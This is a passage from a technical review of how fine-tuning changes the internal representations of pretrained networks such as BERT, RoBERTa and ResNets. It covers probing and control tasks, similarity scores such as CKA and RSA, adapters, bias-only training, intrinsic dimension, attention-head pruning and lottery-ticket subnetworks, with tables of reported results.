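Attention patterns changed mostly near the top as well. In each of BERT's 144 attention heads, a table of weights sets how much each token draws on every other token. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, compared these tables before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks. The last two layers changed most on every task except the detection of duplicate questions. They credit those layers with the gain in accuracy, but did not test this by freezing or restoring the layers. BERT's accuracy on MNLI before fine-tuning was 31.7%, about chance for three labels, so training the output classifier probably explains part of the gain.

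### Familiar text changes more than other text

Merchant and colleagues then compared how much each network's representations had changed on two kinds of text: examples from its own task, MNLI or SQuAD, that it had not trained on, and out-of-domain sentences from Wikipedia. Both networks' representations had changed much more on the task examples.

Kumar and colleagues' distortion theory later relied on the same asymmetry and on a head that no longer fits both kinds of input. Merchant and colleagues did not test for this mismatch, and they could not have done so with the Wikipedia sentences, which had no task labels.

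It is also unclear what "domain" means here. SQuAD's passages and the comparison sentences both come from Wikipedia, so the inputs differed more in form than in subject. Each SQuAD input joined a question to a passage, whereas each Wikipedia input was a single sentence. Merchant and colleagues repeated the test with the questions alone and found a similar trend. This rules out the pairing as the main cause, but the second test still compared questions with statements.

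In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar found a related effect within a single dataset. They grouped the activations by label and measured the distance between every pair of groups, separately for the training and test examples. Before fine-tuning, the two sets of distances were highly correlated. In a 29-million-weight version of BERT, fine-tuning reduced the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72 for part-of-speech tagging and from 0.82 to 0.44 for classifying prepositions by function. Accuracy on the preposition task also fell, from 86.26% to 85.08%. This was the only combination of network and task in which fine-tuning reduced accuracy, so they draw no firm conclusion about the cause. The correlation also fell in cases where accuracy improved.

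### Tasks and networks that lose more

The information that fine-tuning removes depends partly on the new task. Zhou and Srikumar showed this by fine-tuning BERT on one task and probing it for another, identifying the function of prepositions. A preposition such as "in" can express a time or a place, among other things. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it encourages similar representations for them.

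| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance between preposition groups | Probe accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role, a similar task | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging brought all 40 groups closer to their nearest neighbour. Even so, most of the information survived.

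Fine-tuning disturbed RoBERTa and XLNet, two of BERT's successors, more than it disturbed BERT. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, probed every layer of the three models after fine-tuning. BERT kept its linguistic information up to about layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, probe accuracy began to fall at layer 5, and the drop in higher layers exceeded 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Both networks still came within 2% of their original accuracy at their best layers, and the linguistic information was now mostly in the lower layers.

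Part-of-speech information also became less redundant in some networks after fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues ranked neurons by how much a part-of-speech probe relied on them, then trained new probes on the lowest-ranked 5%. Before fine-tuning, these probes were 95.3% accurate in RoBERTa and 91.2% in XLNet. Accuracy fell to 60.4% in RoBERTa after fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment, and to 10.3% in XLNet after fine-tuning on question answering. In BERT it never fell below 93.9%. Probes on the top 5% of neurons were at least 94.7% accurate in every network, so they would not have shown the change.

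An average over several properties can also hide a large loss. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned UniXcoder, a Transformer for program code, to find code that matches a description. Probe scores for token type, syntax and meaning fell by less than two points. The score for control-flow complexity, which depends on how many paths a program can take, fell from 89.8 to 62.2. A probe on random representations scored 34.8, so fine-tuning removed about half of the advantage from pretraining. Shi and colleagues suggest that this property matters little for code search. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves most code properties, which is true of three of the four they tested.

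### The report of distortion in PubMedBERT

*Diagnosing Transformers*, a clinical study by Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), claims to have found distortion directly, but its evidence fits ordinary overfitting better. The study compared five networks of BERT's size on four ways of classifying 2,907 prostate cancer reports. PubMedBERT, pretrained only on abstracts of biomedical papers, had the best average score under linear probing but tied for last place after full fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues write that fine-tuning distorts PubMedBERT's features.

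| Network | Linear probing, average F1 | Fine-tuning, average F1 | Fine-tuning, main tumour grade | Fine-tuning, average of the other three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.493 | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.947 |
| Clinical BioBERT | 0.487 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.494 | 0.913 | 0.770 | 0.961 |

Under linear probing, PubMedBERT led BERT by only 0.001. Fine-tuning nearly doubled PubMedBERT's score, but it fell behind because of one task, grading the main tumour pattern, in which the rarest grade made up 3% of the reports. In the fine-tuned network, the grades overlapped on test reports but not on training reports. On MedNLI, a public clinical dataset, PubMedBERT did better than Clinical BioBERT when the labels were balanced and worse when they were highly unbalanced.

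Hsu and colleagues also used RSA to measure how much the features changed. PubMedBERT changed moderately, about as much as BERT. None of the tests used reports from another hospital, so the study does not address distortion in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

### What a probe's accuracy can show

A probe may succeed because the network has made a property easy to read, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy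 on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorize.

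Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Tagging was slightly more accurate from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the first layer scored higher only because it makes words easier to recognize. The same problem can arise when comparing one layer before and after fine-tuning.

Powerful probes can therefore hide forgetting. If fine-tuning erased grammatical information but left the words recognizable, the probe could relearn many of the tags from the words. In Merchant and colleagues' results, probing the embedding layer alone gave a score of 88.54 on part-of-speech tagging. Zhou and Srikumar's two-layer probes could also hide forgetting this way. Durrani and colleagues used linear probes and checked their selectivity, which makes the large losses in RoBERTa and XLNet more credible.

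Linear probes can err in the opposite direction. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* that a probe's accuracy may fall because the information, though still present, is no longer linearly separable.

Mosbach and colleagues also found gains that did not require new knowledge. They fine-tuned three networks to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They read each sentence either from the summary token or from the average over all tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over the upper six layers:

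| Network | Grammar task: summary token | Grammar task: average of tokens | Sentiment task: summary token | Sentiment task: average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Fine-tuning on the grammar task apparently gathered existing information about word order into the summary token, which the head uses. Probes of the summary token detected word order better after fine-tuning, but most of this gain disappeared when the probe could use every token. Even with the gain, the summary token was not significantly better than the average over tokens had been before fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, the summary token's attention had also spread over more of the sentence. The losses after fine-tuning on the sentiment task were more robust, since they appeared whether the probe used the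 summary token or every token.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give each word a fixed tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that did so well on random tags that it looked like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that the network's own representations help with the random task, so the high accuracy is not due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the representations, which depends less on the probe's settings.

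Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's reasoning will work when patched into the model. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

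### Information that a network contains but does not use

Belinkov's caution that a network may not use the information a probe finds applies even to selective probes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretrained BERT uses a property by removing information about it and measuring the effect on word prediction. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the final activations, deleted the directions the classifier used, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label.

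Deleting directions does damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any deletion:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
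| Broad parts of speech | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion hurt word prediction. BERT could see the words in this test. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in pretraining, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so a property's importance also depends on whether the words are visible. The result for dependency labels is less informative than it looks, because the procedure deleted 738 of 768 directions and deleting random directions was almost as harmful.

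Kovaleva and colleagues ran a similar test on fine-tuned networks, which these experiments did not cover. They had found two attention heads in pretrained BERT that linked words with related roles, such as an emotion and the person who feels it. After fine-tuning, they disabled each head by making it attend equally to every token, and accuracy did not fall on any task. This supports Merchant and colleagues' suggestion that linguistic information can survive without contributing to predictions, although the test covers only one kind of information, and another head might have supplied the same links.

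### Two ways in which similarity scores mislead

Similarity scores such as CKA do not depend on a probe, but they give most weight to the features that vary most. Ding and colleagues (2021) and Davari and colleagues (2022) showed that CKA can miss important changes and react to unimportant ones. The earlier invented example, with four photographs, an animal feature and an outdoor feature, illustrates the arithmetic.

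Suppose the animal feature is 3 or −3, the outdoor feature is 1 or −1, and fine-tuning erases the outdoor feature. Before fine-tuning, XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and a norm of 36.22. Afterwards, YᵀY has 36 and 0 on its diagonal and a norm of 36. The squared norm of YᵀX is 1,296, so CKA is 1,296 / (36.22 × 36), or 0.99, even though no head could now tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

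Now let both features be 1 or −1 again. Suppose fine-tuning changes only one value, raising the outdoor feature of one outdoor photograph of an animal from 1 to 11. A head that checks whether each feature is positive still gives the same answers for all four photographs. But CKA falls to 0.55, lower than the 0.71 from erasing one of two equally strong features.

RSA with cosine similarity, the version that Merchant and colleagues used, behaves much the same way, giving 0.99 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. They warn that RSA can pick up signals irrelevant to a network's behaviour, which is one reason they averaged over three pretrained copies. Averaging reduces chance variation but does not give weak features more weight in the score.

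Researchers also disagree on what counts as a high score. Zhou and Srikumar found that after fine-tuning, the distances between label groups in BERT's upper layers correlated at more than 0.5 with the original distances. They called this surprisingly high and concluded that fine-tuning changes those layers only "slightly". Shi and colleagues also used correlations between tables of distances, but they took values above 0.8 to indicate fair similarity and values below 0.5 to indicate dissimilarity.

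### Which findings rest on interventions

Freezing or replacing layers avoids these problems because it measures the effect on a task directly. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on five code tasks, similarity was a useful but inexact guide to which layers needed to change. The bottom nine of UniXcoder's twelve layers kept a similarity above 0.8 on all five tasks, which suggests that they could stay frozen. Freezing them lowered the code search score only from 0.720 to 0.718. For code generation, it lowered a measure of overlap with the correct program from 33.82 to 31.33, though the share of exact matches rose slightly, from 17.4% to 18.1%.

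Mosbach and colleagues attached BERT's original word-prediction head to a fine-tuned network and found that it predicted hidden words less well than before. They then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the pretrained ones, starting from the top, and found that most of the decline came from the last layers, in both BERT and RoBERTa. The old head no longer fitted the new features, but this does not establish whether the information it needed was gone.

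When Durrani and colleagues removed the bottom six layers of each model, BERT lost 5.6 points on MNLI and RoBERTa lost 24.8. Their explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates RoBERTa's linguistic information in the lower layers. But removing those layers also changes the input to the layers above, and RoBERTa may tolerate that change less well than BERT.

The best-supported finding about BERT is therefore that MNLI and SQuAD require changes only in the upper layers, while parsing requires changes in lower layers too. The claim that most linguistic information survives fine-tuning depends on probes, and it holds better for BERT than for RoBERTa or XLNet. Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that attention patterns change most in the last layers comes from measuring similarity, but the freezing and replacement experiments also point to those layers.

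The evidence that fine-tuning changes BERT's representations more on the task's own text than on other text comes only from RSA. Distortion could explain this difference, but so could a strong new feature that separates the task's labels and responds mainly to the task's own text. Such a feature would lower the similarity score even if every older feature stayed intact. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need labelled text from both sources to test whether one head still fits both.

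## Whether a frozen network with small added modules is enough

The freezing experiments on BERT still let its upper layers change. A stricter test freezes every pretrained layer and trains only adapters, which are small modules inserted between the layers. If the pretrained features are enough for new tasks, this network should score as well as a fully fine-tuned one, and it often does. But an adapter is a small network that can compute new features, so equal scores do not prove that the pretrained features are being reused.

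### Residual adapters on ten kinds of image

Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, put an adapter after each 3×3 convolution of a 28-layer ResNet. The adapter computes

g(x) = x + α ∗ x

Here x is the output of the convolution, with one channel per filter. α is a set of 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at each position in the picture. If α is zero, the adapter passes x on unchanged. With 256 channels, the convolution has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. Its adapter has 256 × 256 = 65,536, a ninth as many, so each new task adds about 11% to the size of the network.

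They tested the adapters on the Visual Decathlon, a set of ten classification datasets that they assembled. It includes ImageNet, aircraft, flowers, traffic signs, house numbers and handwritten characters. For each dataset, a method earns

1,000 × ((E_max − E) / E_max)² points

where E is its error rate and E_max is twice the error rate of full fine-tuning. A method with an error rate above E_max earns nothing. Full fine-tuning gets 250 points per dataset, or 2,500 in total.

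| Method | Mean accuracy | Decathlon score |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 70.3% | 1,625 |
| Linear probing | 54.3% | 544 |
| Only normalization scales and shifts, plus head | 71.8% | 1,363 |
| Residual adapters, standard weight decay | 73.9% | 2,118 |
| Residual adapters, weight decay chosen per dataset | 76.9% | 2,621 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.5% | 2,500 |

Linear probing did worse than training from scratch. On the house numbers dataset it reached 43.5%, against 96.6% for full fine-tuning, so a weighted sum of the final ImageNet features is far from enough for some of these tasks. Adapters closed the gap, but only with the right weight decay, a penalty that pulls the trained weights towards zero. On the flowers dataset, which has about 2,000 pictures, stronger decay raised the adapters' accuracy from 66.2% to 81.7%. Since an adapter with zero weights leaves the pretrained network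 unchanged, this suggests that staying close to the original features helped. Rebuffi and colleagues describe tuning the weight decay only for the adapters, so the adapters' small lead over full fine-tuning may not be meaningful.

The position of the trainable weights mattered as well as their number. Unfreezing the last two convolutional layers gave a model of the same total size, but it reached only 64.7%.

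These adapters could only blend existing filters. Ignoring normalization, the adapter replaces filter f_c with

f_c + Σ_d α_cd · f_d

For example, it can add a vertical-edge filter to a horizontal-edge filter to get a diagonal one. But if each filter's weights sum to zero, no blend of them responds to a uniformly bright patch. In *Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2018) also tried a parallel version, which applies α to the convolution's input and adds the result to its output. This changes the central weight of each 3×3 filter, so it can produce a filter that responds to brightness.

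With a 26-layer network, full fine-tuning scored 3,096, the original adapters 3,159 and the parallel ones 3,412. Blending existing filters was therefore enough to match full fine-tuning on average, which supports the reuse view. But a blended filter changes the input to every later layer, so later features can still become new. The original adapters also had to be in place during ImageNet pretraining, and adding them afterwards lowered accuracy by an average of 1.73 points over four datasets. The parallel version works with any pretrained network, but it needed adapters at every depth. It scored 3,159 with adapters only in the last third of the network and 2,610 with adapters only in the first third.

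### Bottleneck adapters in BERT

For text, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two adapters into each BERT layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. An adapter takes a token's d features, h, and computes

h + W_up · σ(W_down · h + b₁) + b₂

The down-projection W_down reduces the d features to m numbers, the nonlinearity σ transforms them, and the up-projection W_up expands them back to d numbers. The residual connection then adds the original h. Both projections start with weights close to zero, so the adapted network initially behaves almost exactly like the pretrained one. Performance dropped when the starting weights were much larger.

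In BERT-base, the smaller version, d is 768. With m = 64, the count is:

- two projections of 64 × 768 weights: 98,304
- biases, 64 + 768: 832
- total per adapter: 99,136
- total for 24 adapters: 2,379,264, or about 2.2% of BERT-base's 110 million weights

Training also adjusts the normalization parameters, about 40,000 in all, and the head.

Houlsby and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning on GLUE, a benchmark of English sentence tasks that includes MNLI. With the larger BERT, adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning 80.4. They chose the adapter size m separately for each task, and fixing m at 64 lowered the average to 79.6. On SQuAD, adapters with m = 2 still reached an F1 of 89.9, against 90.7 for full fine-tuning.

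Training only some of the network's existing weights was less efficient than adding adapters. On MNLI with BERT-base, fine-tuning only the top layer changed about 9 million weights and gave 77.8% accuracy, while adapters with about 2 million weights gave 83.7%. Full fine-tuning gave 84.4%. Training the normalization parameters alone lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

To see which adapters mattered, the researchers removed some of them after training. Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%, and removing them from the lowest five layers barely affected MNLI. This agrees with Merchant and colleagues' finding that MNLI needs changes only near the top. Removing all the adapters lowered MNLI accuracy to 37%, the result of always guessing the most common label. The trained system therefore needed its adapters. But its head had been trained on adapted features,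 so this does not show how well a head trained on the original features would have performed.

Stickland and Murray (2019), in *BERT and PALs*, also added small modules but did not freeze BERT. They trained one shared BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks together, with a small attention module for each task beside every layer. The system had 1.13 times as many parameters as BERT-base and averaged 80.4, against 79.6 for eight separately fine-tuned copies. The gain came entirely from the smallest task, an inference dataset called RTE, which rose from 66.4 to 76.0, while the other seven tasks averaged slightly lower. The result shows that one set of changed features can serve eight tasks, but it is little evidence about the original features because BERT was also trained. In brief trials with BERT frozen, Stickland and Murray needed more added parameters to approach full fine-tuning.

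### Training only biases, or a few hundred numbers

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where the bias b shifts each unit's output by a fixed amount. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) froze all of BERT's weight matrices and trained only the biases and the head. The biases make up 0.09% of BERT-base, roughly 100,000 numbers. Each unit still responds to the same pattern in its input, but training can change how strong that pattern must be to activate the unit.

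On GLUE's validation data, BERT-base averaged 82.4 when only the biases and the head were trained, 82.3 with full fine-tuning and 62.1 when only the head was trained. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining and teaches the network little new about language. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters instead of the biases gave 78.5, about four fifths of the improvement over training the head alone. Biases worked better than random parameters, but most of the improvement did not depend on choosing them.

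Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, went further and asked how few numbers training needs. They wrote the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·z

where θ₀ holds the D pretrained weights, z holds d trainable numbers that start at zero, and P is a fixed random table that turns d numbers into D. With d = 1, training can only move the weights back and forth along one random line. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. The table gives their estimates from a version that also learns one scaling factor per layer.

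| Network | Paraphrases (MRPC, 3,700 examples) | Duplicate questions (QQP, 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

A low intrinsic dimension limits how much information training can add, but it does not mean that most weights stay unchanged. The 207 numbers for the paraphrase task change weights throughout the network. They fit in less than a kilobyte, and the rest of the information needed for the task must come from θ₀, the architecture or the random table.

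The 90% threshold is lenient, however. In Ben-Zaken and colleagues' results on film-review sentiment, a frozen BERT-base with a trained head already scored 81.7, 89% of the 92.0 from full fine-tuning. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that measured dimensions also depend on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer.

The change in intrinsic dimension during pretraining is more informative than any single estimate. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base again from random weights and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used those tasks. The architecture stayed the same, so the fall must come from how pretraining changed the weights.

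### The same small parts on random features

A few trained parameters can produce new behaviour as well as expose old behaviour. In an adapter, a hidden unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) responds only when two yes-or-no features a and b are both present, even if no pretrained unit detected that combination. With m = 64, the 24 adapters add 1,536 hidden units to BERT-base. *K for the Price of 1* (Mudrakarta, Sandler and colleagues, 2018) shows that even one bias can matter, using a small four-layer network that maps four separate ranges of input to the same range of output. Changing one bias from 0 to −0.425 reduces the four ranges to one.

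A useful control is to train the same small parts on an untrained network. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) froze ResNets at their random starting weights and trained only the scale and shift that batch normalization applies to each feature. In a 110-layer network, these are 8,300 parameters, or 0.48% of the total. The network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 93.3% for training every weight. An 866-layer version reached 82%.

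Training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the scale and shift lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 17 to 21 points. In the networks where the scale and shift were trained, between a quarter and a third of the scales ended up almost at zero, and setting those scales exactly to zero did not affect accuracy. Training the scale and shift worked partly by selecting useful random features and switching off others.

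These random networks had not been pretrained, so they had no knowledge of aeroplanes or frogs to expose. A good score from a few trained parameters therefore doesn't establish reuse. The evidence for reuse is how much better those parameters work on pretrained features than on random ones. Random features are a poor substitute on a harder task such as ImageNet, where a 200-layer random network reached 32% top-five accuracy, and at most 57% when the head was trained as well.

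In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) compared frozen pretrained layers with frozen random ones. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a Transformer pretrained on text, and trained only its input and output layers, normalization parameters and position embeddings on other kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network reached 68.2% accuracy and the randomly initialized one 61.7%. On handwritten digits, the scores were 98.0% and 91.7%. A linear classifier on the raw pixels also reaches about 92% on the digits, so the random layers seem to have contributed nothing there. Text pretraining helped with images, but most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not depend on it.

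Random networks do not always do this well. In *3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026), LoRA, which trains small low-rank changes to weight matrices, performed no better than chance on a random network. By contrast, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that random transformers reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks when only their input and output embeddings were trained. A random-network control therefore has to use the same task and the same trainable parts as the result it checks. Houlsby's and Ben-Zaken's experiments on BERT lack such a control, and the closest substitute is the fall in intrinsic dimension during RoBERTa's pretraining.

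### Frozen features with a large model on top

In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of BERT-base and ELMo. For the frozen versions, they fed features from every layer into a separate neural network designed for each type of task.

| Task | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT, frozen | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
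| Sentiment | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

Frozen BERT matched fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, but much of its accuracy came from the large model on top. In Ben-Zaken and colleagues' experiments, frozen BERT-base with only a linear head scored 42.4 on MNLI. The same frozen network can therefore look sufficient or nearly useless, depending on the model that uses its features.

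Frozen BERT fell furthest behind fine-tuned BERT on paraphrase and sentence-similarity tasks. Peters and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps most when the target task resembles pretraining, and BERT also compares two texts in its next-sentence pretraining task. They acknowledge that architecture may matter too, since ELMo reads words in sequence and is poorly suited to relating two sentences. The gap may also be due to the amount of data. Both tasks have only a few thousand training examples, while MNLI has 393,000, and a large new model may need more to learn to use the frozen features.

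### Large and distant tasks

Adapters and bias training show the opposite pattern, falling behind when there is plenty of data. The scores below are for the larger BERT on GLUE's test sets:

| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Bottleneck adapters | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
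| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Inference (RTE) | 2,500 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 72.0 |

Ben-Zaken and colleagues found the same trend within one task. Training only the biases beat full fine-tuning on small subsets of SQuAD but did worse on larger ones. For images, Rebuffi and colleagues report that adapters did better than full fine-tuning on two smaller datasets, but on MIT Places, which has more than 2 million pictures, adapters reached 47.2% and full fine-tuning reached 51.1%.

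Adapters may therefore succeed on tasks with little data partly because they overfit less. *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation* (2021) found that adapters resist overfitting better than full fine-tuning does. If full fine-tuning overfits, an adapter can match it even when the adapter's features are not the best ones for the task. Overfitting is a smaller problem with hundreds of thousands of examples, so full fine-tuning's lead there suggests that changing the pretrained layers further helped.

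Some methods suffer more than others when the new task is far from the pretraining data. On house numbers in the Visual Decathlon, training only the normalization parameters scored 21 points, compared with 192 for residual adapters and 250 for full fine-tuning. On handwritten characters, the adapters beat full fine-tuning, with 89.6% accuracy against 87.7%. Turkoglu and colleagues' singular-value method, which also only rescales what the pretrained network already contains, fell well short on crop classification. Much of the adapters' success on distant tasks therefore seems to depend on their ability to combine features in new ways.

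## Whether a part of pretrained BERT already does the task

Adapters add parts to a frozen network, but researchers have also removed parts of BERT to see whether the remaining subnetwork could do the task alone. On the reweighting account, pretraining has already built what a task needs, so selecting the right weights might replace fine-tuning. Several groups found small subnetworks that score well, but most of these groups also trained the weights they kept. Their results show that the removed weights were redundant, but don't show that the subnetwork could do the task before this training.

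### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, started with a BERT-base that they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence-inference task. They multiplied the output of each of its 144 attention heads by a switch ξ, which is 1 when the attention head is on and 0 when it is off. They then removed attention heads as follows:

1. Score each attention head by E|∂L/∂ξ|, the average size of the change in the loss L when its switch moves slightly.
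2. Rescale the scores within each layer.
3. Switch off the lowest-scoring 10%.
4. Measure accuracy without any retraining, then switch off the next 10%.

Without the absolute value, an attention head that helps on some examples and hurts on others could get a score near zero.

About 40% of BERT's attention heads could be removed without a noticeable loss in performance, compared with 20% in a large translation model. Removing more made performance drop sharply. Keeping only the best attention head in any single layer of BERT reduced accuracy by less than one point. But the other 11 layers were still intact, so this does not show that the remaining head does the task alone. The network had also been fine-tuned, so the experiment provides little evidence about what pretrained BERT could do.

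In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed attention heads from translation models, not BERT, while continuing to train them so that the network could adapt. They put a gate on each head and added a penalty for open gates to the training loss. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, by 0.15. With film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

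The last attention heads pruned had recognizable functions, such as attending to the next word or to a verb's object. However, some functions moved between heads during pruning, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that after such changes, the surviving heads no longer correspond clearly to the original ones.

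Voita and colleagues also trained the reduced architectures from random weights. With 26 of 144 attention heads left, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model. The smaller model could therefore reach most of the full model's score without the other 118 heads or the full model's trained weights. A possible explanation is that about one attention head per hidden feature is enough, which *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds in a simplified theoretical model of attention.

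### Pruning weights and resetting the rest

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy if trained alone. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, looked for such subnetworks with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Fine-tune pretrained BERT on the task.
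2. Delete the 10% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the other weights to their pretrained values.
4. Repeat until the chosen share of weights is gone.
5. Fine-tune the resulting subnetwork and measure its score.

Suppose three weights start at 0.80, 0.03 and −0.40, and fine-tuning moves them to 0.79, 0.02 and −0.42. The procedure deletes the second weight and resets the other two to 0.80 and −0.40.

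Chen and colleagues call a subnetwork matching if, after fine-tuning, it scores no more than one standard deviation below full BERT. The table gives the largest share of weights they could remove on each task. The last three columns are for control subnetworks of the same size.

| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Matching subnetwork | Random choice of weights | Same positions, random values | Same positions, shuffled pretrained values |
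|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| Pronoun reference (WNLI) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| Question–answer pairs (QNLI) | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
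| Inference (RTE) | 60% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
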